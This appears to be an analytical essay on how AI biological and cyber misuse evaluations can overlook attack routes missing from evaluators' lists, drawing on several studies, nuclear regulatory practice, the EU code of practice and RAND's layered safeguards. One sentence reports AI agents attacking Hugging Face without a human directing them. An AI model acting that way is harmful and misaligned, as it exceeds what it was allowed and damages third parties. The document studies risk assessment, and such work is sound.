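### Capabilities that many routes share

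Suppose the office also has a 300-kilogram safe, and evaluators find that a burglar coached by an AI system can't work out how to move it. Their list of ways in includes the front door but misses the window. They are still right that he can't take the safe, because he would have to move it whichever way he came in.

The best argument for indicator batteries extends this reasoning to general capabilities such as troubleshooting. Almost any long practical project goes wrong somewhere, so a model that can't help a beginner troubleshoot probably can't get them through a long unlisted route either. A clear failure at troubleshooting could then act as a blocking set for routes both on and off the list.

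A failure covers an unlisted route only if four things are true:

- The route includes a step that needs the capability.
- That step is at least as hard as the version the model failed.
- The actor can't complete the step some other way, for example by hiring someone.
- The model failed because it lacks the ability, and not because the test was poor.

Evaluators can rule out the harm only if all four hold for every unlisted route that would matter. They can't check this route by route, so they need a general reason, such as the weight of the safe. Even a good reason may fail, depending on how they define the harm. If the harm is the loss of the cash inside, the burglar could open the safe where it stands, and its weight wouldn't matter.

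The listed routes offer some evidence about unlisted ones. Suppose all ten routes on a list need a certain capability. Even if those ten were a random sample of all routes, up to 26% of all routes could work without that capability, at 95% confidence. The sample is unlikely to be random, since evaluators may have missed the unlisted routes because those routes work differently.

If only the third condition fails, someone may be able to cause the harm without the model's help at that step. The developer can still make the much narrower claim that its model doesn't provide the missing capability.

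### Cheap tests and easy tests

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence about whether AI increases the risk of biological attacks. Theoretical arguments rank lowest, followed by tests of a model on a computer, laboratory trials with people, and actual attacks or near misses.

Computer tests rank below trials, but they are far cheaper. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that, so researchers can run it on every release.

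Repeated tests are useful even when the list of routes is incomplete. If a new model does no better than an older one across a wide range of tests, it probably opens few routes that the older model didn't, including routes nobody has thought of. This inference holds only if the scores reflect general ability. A model that gained one unusual skill could open a new route without improving on any of the tests.

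SecureBio also suggests using trials to decide which benchmarks to trust. Researchers would look at where AI advice helped or misled participants, find test questions that measure the same thing, and use those questions to assess later models. Because the questions would be matched to the tasks in the trial, they would be less reliable for assessing a route that requires other tasks.

SecureBio says evaluators can be more confident that a model poses no "corresponding real-world risk" if it still clearly lacks certain knowledge after they have done everything they can to draw out its ability. This confidence applies only to risks that depend on the missing knowledge. SecureBio adds that wrongly dismissing a biological risk is far worse than wrongly suspecting one.

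Failure is most informative when the test is easier than anything a real attack would require, because a model that fails the test should also fail at the attack. Evaluators therefore have to compare the test's difficulty with the attack's. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Those experts can presumably do virology, so a model that scored 15% might still know enough to be dangerous.

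### Assumptions behind a reassuring result

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that reassuring results depend heavily on assumptions that developers should state and justify. Safety cases often assume that if a model doesn't show a capability in tests, it probably can't cause harm with it. Even if this is true, it applies only to capabilities that somebody thought to test. To conclude that the model is safe, a developer must also assume that every serious route to harm requires at least one of the tested capabilities.

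Barnett and Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations would overlook important threats or fail to draw out a model's full ability. They suggested, for example, that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that people miss. Evaluators who based their tests on past human attacks would have no reason to look for that ability.

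Barnett and Thiergart also give an example of a test that understated a model's ability. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain kind of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. They conclude that tests can show the least a model can do, but not the most.

This is a strong objection to relying on a low score for a difficult task. It is weaker when a model fails much easier tasks despite good tools and repeated attempts, though that failure is still evidence rather than proof.

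They accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse if evaluators are better than attackers at finding and exploiting every route to it. Evaluators may well be better than an amateur, but they might not match a government's hackers. They also lose much of their advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because attackers can then modify the model as they like. The same tests can therefore support a claim that amateurs couldn't misuse the model without supporting that claim about states.

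### What biological tests leave out

In a June 2025 review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. They found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

They considered low scores on such questions a good sign that a model adds little risk, but found high scores very hard to interpret. The tests barely covered hands-on laboratory skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, two physical obstacles that skeptics emphasize. Omitting these steps could make a high score look more alarming than it should. Barnett and Thiergart worry more about omitted routes, which could make a score look less alarming than it should. The same set of tests can have both flaws.

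By then, models scored near the maximum on most of the public benchmarks, so those benchmarks could rarely produce the low scores that Ho and Berg found reassuring. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, since the tests couldn't rule out serious help to amateurs. The missing physical steps made the danger uncertain but didn't show that it was small.

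Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, called for more precise threat models. They described a chain that runs from a harmful intention to an idea, then to biological data, a live agent and its release. Most studies at the time tested only whether a model helped people find information and plan. Peppin and colleagues knew of none that measured how this help affected the later stages, so they recommended analyzing the whole chain and using clear comparison groups.

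The conclusion that AI posed no immediate biological risk concerned the models of 2024, so it is a poor guide to current ones. The accompanying criticism of the methods remains more relevant, and the Active Site trial has since addressed part of it by testing laboratory work.

But a company can also use the lack of a precise threat model as a reason not to look for a danger. Three of the paper's authors were at Cohere, an AI company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Cohere's safety framework excludes nuclear risks and AI systems that copy themselves, partly because studies of them often lack "clear theoretical threat models." A vague threat model is as good a reason to doubt a low risk estimate as a high one.

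### Nine scenarios from hundreds

Another approach is to model a few representative routes in detail. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for the research organization SaferAI. They described each scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. The attackers range from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* counts 560 possible combinations.

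With advice from four cybersecurity experts, the team reduced these to nine. It favored attacks that had been common in the past and dropped any that were unrealistic, near duplicates, or unlikely to become much easier with AI. The nine range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by states.

These rules make some omissions predictable. Favoring common attacks tends to exclude routes that AI has only just made practical. The modelers also drop attacks that AI is unlikely to help with, which requires them to judge AI's effect before they have used the models to estimate it. They acknowledge the bias toward past attacks, but suggest that new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

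Those 12 months are now almost over. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them, and in October thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. None of the nine scenarios has an AI agent as the attacker, and none pairs an OC4 or OC5 attacker with a financial target. AI may have played little part in the Binance theft, and two incidents aren't enough to estimate how much risk the scenarios omit, but $6.3 billion is a large loss to leave out of models that measure harm in dollars per year.

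The models also show how the shared-capability argument can fail on a listed route. Murray and colleagues estimated AI's effect using two benchmarks: Cybench, which consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. For their baseline, in which AI gives attackers negligible help, they assumed a model that can't solve even the easiest benchmark task. But that model might still write a persuasive phishing message, which is most of what the first scenario requires. The team says the lack of tests for deceiving people is a limitation.

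The scenarios may be more useful for comparing steps within one attack. In the scenario where ransomware targets small companies, experts estimated that attackers without AI would find it harder to gain higher privileges than to move between machines. They estimated the reverse for attackers using the best AI of late 2025. A company worried about that attack could use this comparison even if the other eight scenarios were badly chosen.

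### Asking experts for the total

In the comments on SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader suggested simply describing a new model to cybersecurity experts and asking how much damage it will do each year. The experts could then allow for factors the scenarios omit. For example, attackers may try harder once an attack becomes profitable, defenders may spend more after heavy losses, and AI may make new kinds of attack possible.

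The modelers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. They cited a textbook that refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates. When experts answer one broad question, they may each imagine a different scenario. A single total also doesn't show which steps create the risk, so it helps little in choosing defenses.

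The easier agreement did not impress the reader. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine or what the model leaves out. Asking only about the steps then hides that disagreement. The modelers conceded that errors in combining the answers might cancel out the benefit of narrow questions, and that they hadn't compared the two approaches. They hope to eventually use direct estimates to check the detailed ones.

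The difference between the scenarios' combined risk and experts' estimate of the total could also be a starting point for estimating the missing risk. If the scenarios add up to $60 million a year and experts put the total at $100 million, the $40 million difference reflects unlisted routes and errors in both estimates. The experts should give their total before they see the scenarios, because people shown a partial list tend to underestimate what is missing. Even then, they can't deliberately allow for a kind of attack that none of them has imagined.

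### How nuclear regulators treat omissions

American nuclear regulators once relied on a claim much like a blocking set. They argued that even the worst accident would have almost no consequences because physical barriers would keep the radiation in. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, experts recognized in 1966 that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were improbable, which eventually led them to estimate the probabilities.

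The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls uncertainty about omissions "completeness uncertainty" and treats known omissions differently from unknown ones. Analysts might knowingly leave out fires, or accidents while the reactor is shut down. They can then add the missing part, show that it wouldn't affect the decision, or calculate a cautious upper limit for it.

Nobody can calculate an upper limit on the risk of unimagined accidents. For these, the commission relies on protections outside the risk model. It expects several independent layers of defense, a margin between normal operation and failure, and monitoring after a change. A low calculated risk does not by itself justify a change to a plant.

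AI evaluators could start with the omissions they already know about. AISI knew that its Zero Energy range had no employees to deceive, and Murray and colleagues knew that they had no test of social engineering. Evaluators can list such gaps beside the result and estimate a limit for each, or narrow their conclusion to exclude them.

The comparison has limits, because reactors change slowly and have decades of records, and accidents don't adapt as attackers do.

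### When the allowance outweighs the list

An allowance for unlisted routes matters more as the listed risks fall. Suppose a company expects to lose $9,000 a year to burglars who use listed routes, and allows another $1,000 for unlisted ones. It then improves its defenses on the listed routes twice, each time cutting those losses by 90%, which brings them down to $90. If the allowance is still $1,000, it has gone from a tenth of the total expected loss to more than nine-tenths.

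| | Listed routes | Allowance | Total | Allowance as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $9,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| After the first improvement | $900 | $1,000 | $1,900 | 53% |
| After the second improvement | $90 | $1,000 | $1,090 | 92% |

At first, a 50% error in the company's allowance for undiscovered routes would change the total by only 5%. By the end, almost the whole estimate is a guess about those routes, and eliminating the last $90 from known routes would reduce the total by about 8%.

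The company might instead set the allowance at one-ninth of the listed losses. The starting total would be the same, but the final total would be only $100. This lower total would be right only if the improvements worked equally well on unlisted routes. A stronger front lock doesn't protect the window, so the company should normally keep the allowance fixed unless it has evidence that a defense also works on unlisted routes.

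The allowance may need to rise, because some burglars will switch to unlisted routes. The first improvement prevents $8,100 of losses on listed routes. If a tenth of that moves, the allowance should rise by $810 to $1,810, which makes the total $2,710.

Choosing the original $1,000 allowance is the hardest part. Evaluators could base it on the share of later incidents that didn't fit their list, the overlap between independent lists, or the gap between modeled and direct estimates. Each method is weak, so it makes sense to calculate the total with several allowances. If the developer would release the model with an allowance of $500 but not with one of $2,000, it should say that its decision depends mostly on a guess.

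Another search for routes doesn't reduce the danger by itself. It may show that the allowance for unlisted routes was too high, or find one of those routes so that someone can list it and defend against it.

### Assumptions, margins and expiry dates

Developers can't always quantify the risk from threats missing from their list, but they can state the assumptions that would make their conclusion wrong if false. Evaluators testing a safe, for example, might write that they assume the burglar works alone, has no lifting equipment and wants the safe itself rather than the cash. A reader who knows that a moving company parks its trucks next door can challenge the conclusion without rerunning any test.

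A safety margin is a gap between what the developer considers acceptable and the point at which it expects serious danger. The margin has to be on the estimate that might be wrong. Suppose evaluators raise the alarm when an AI system helps 20% of beginners pick the lock, instead of waiting for 50%. They will get an earlier warning of a break-in through the front door, but no warning of one through the window. To allow for routes missing from the list, they need a margin on the estimate of total risk, or on a general capability that most routes would require.

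An expiry date makes the developer review the list even if nothing obvious has gone wrong. The developer should review it sooner after giving the model a new tool, publishing its weights, or learning of an attack that fits no listed route. A better method of drawing out the model's abilities should also prompt an early review, since the model may then succeed at tasks it failed before. Expiry dates do little good if evaluators only rerun the same tests, because those tests will still omit any route that was missing from the list.

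### What Europe asks for and how companies score

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet those duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code asks signatories to develop scenarios for each serious risk, model the risk with at least state-of-the-art methods, and estimate how likely and severe the harm is. Developers choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, provided both are "appropriate."

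The code includes most of the precautions described above. Signatories must:

- include open-ended testing, partly to find unexpected behavior
- apply a safety margin that allows for the limits of their assessments, including the accuracy of similar assessments in the past
- describe foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing a model would no longer hold
- review their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate

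The text on margins gives weak testing as an example of a limitation but doesn't mention missing scenarios. A developer could therefore follow its examples closely and still make no allowance for unlisted routes.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the most detailed scores for company frameworks. It assessed twelve against SaferAI's own criteria, which resemble parts of the code but don't measure compliance with it. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. On risk modeling, Meta scored highest with 41%, xAI was second with 31%, and the lowest score was 4%. No company scored above 10% for finding previously unknown risks, and none published the probability or severity of its modeled scenarios.

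The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its framework promises. They also predate the version of Anthropic's policy published in February 2026. That matters because Anthropic scored highest overall, and the earlier version of its policy already promised to make the case that the company had "mapped the most likely and consequential threat models" for models that needed comprehensive tests.

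A company can rate well on risk modeling but poorly on a broader index. xAI came second on risk modeling partly because it published a five-step route to a biological or chemical weapon, which no other company had done. But it was one of three companies with a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which also covers matters such as governance and transparency. Publishing a route lets outsiders look for gaps, but it doesn't show that the company would act on any they found.

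### Defenses that work on unlisted routes

Some defenses work even if nobody has predicted the attacker's route. In the burglary example, suppose the company posts a guard who catches half of all thieves as they leave, whichever way they came in. After the two earlier improvements, he would cut the expected loss from $1,090 to $545. Perfecting the defenses on the listed routes would cut it only to $1,000.

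RAND (2026) similarly argues that no single safeguard is enough against biological attacks that involve AI, and proposes nine that work together. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of biological products and their buyers. Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker and responding quickly to outbreaks. The last two are monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs among companies and governments.

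Some of these safeguards depend more than others on the list of routes. Screening purchases does nothing about an attacker who steals what he needs. Monitoring AI use can reveal a suspicious pattern even when each request looks harmless, but it misses someone who runs a model on his own computer. A rapid response to an outbreak can limit the harm no matter how the attacker obtained the pathogen, but it starts only after people are in danger.

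Which safeguards matter most also depends on the actor. RAND suggests that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone person with few resources, while higher costs and a greater risk of getting caught may better deter a state or a well-funded group. It centers its strategy on detection because determined actors with enough resources can get around barriers.

Layered safeguards help less when one weakness defeats several of them. Three independent safeguards that each stop 70% of attacks let only 2.7% through, but if all three rely on the same warning sign and miss the same attacks, 30% get through. Developers and governments need to test the layers together, using attack routes that the designers didn't consider.

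RAND expects some of the safeguards to take years to build, and says several would lose their effectiveness if the United States acted alone. Detection across companies also needs shared systems that no single company or country can provide. Until these safeguards and systems exist, a developer that relies on other people's defenses to cover the routes missing from its list should check that those defenses already work.
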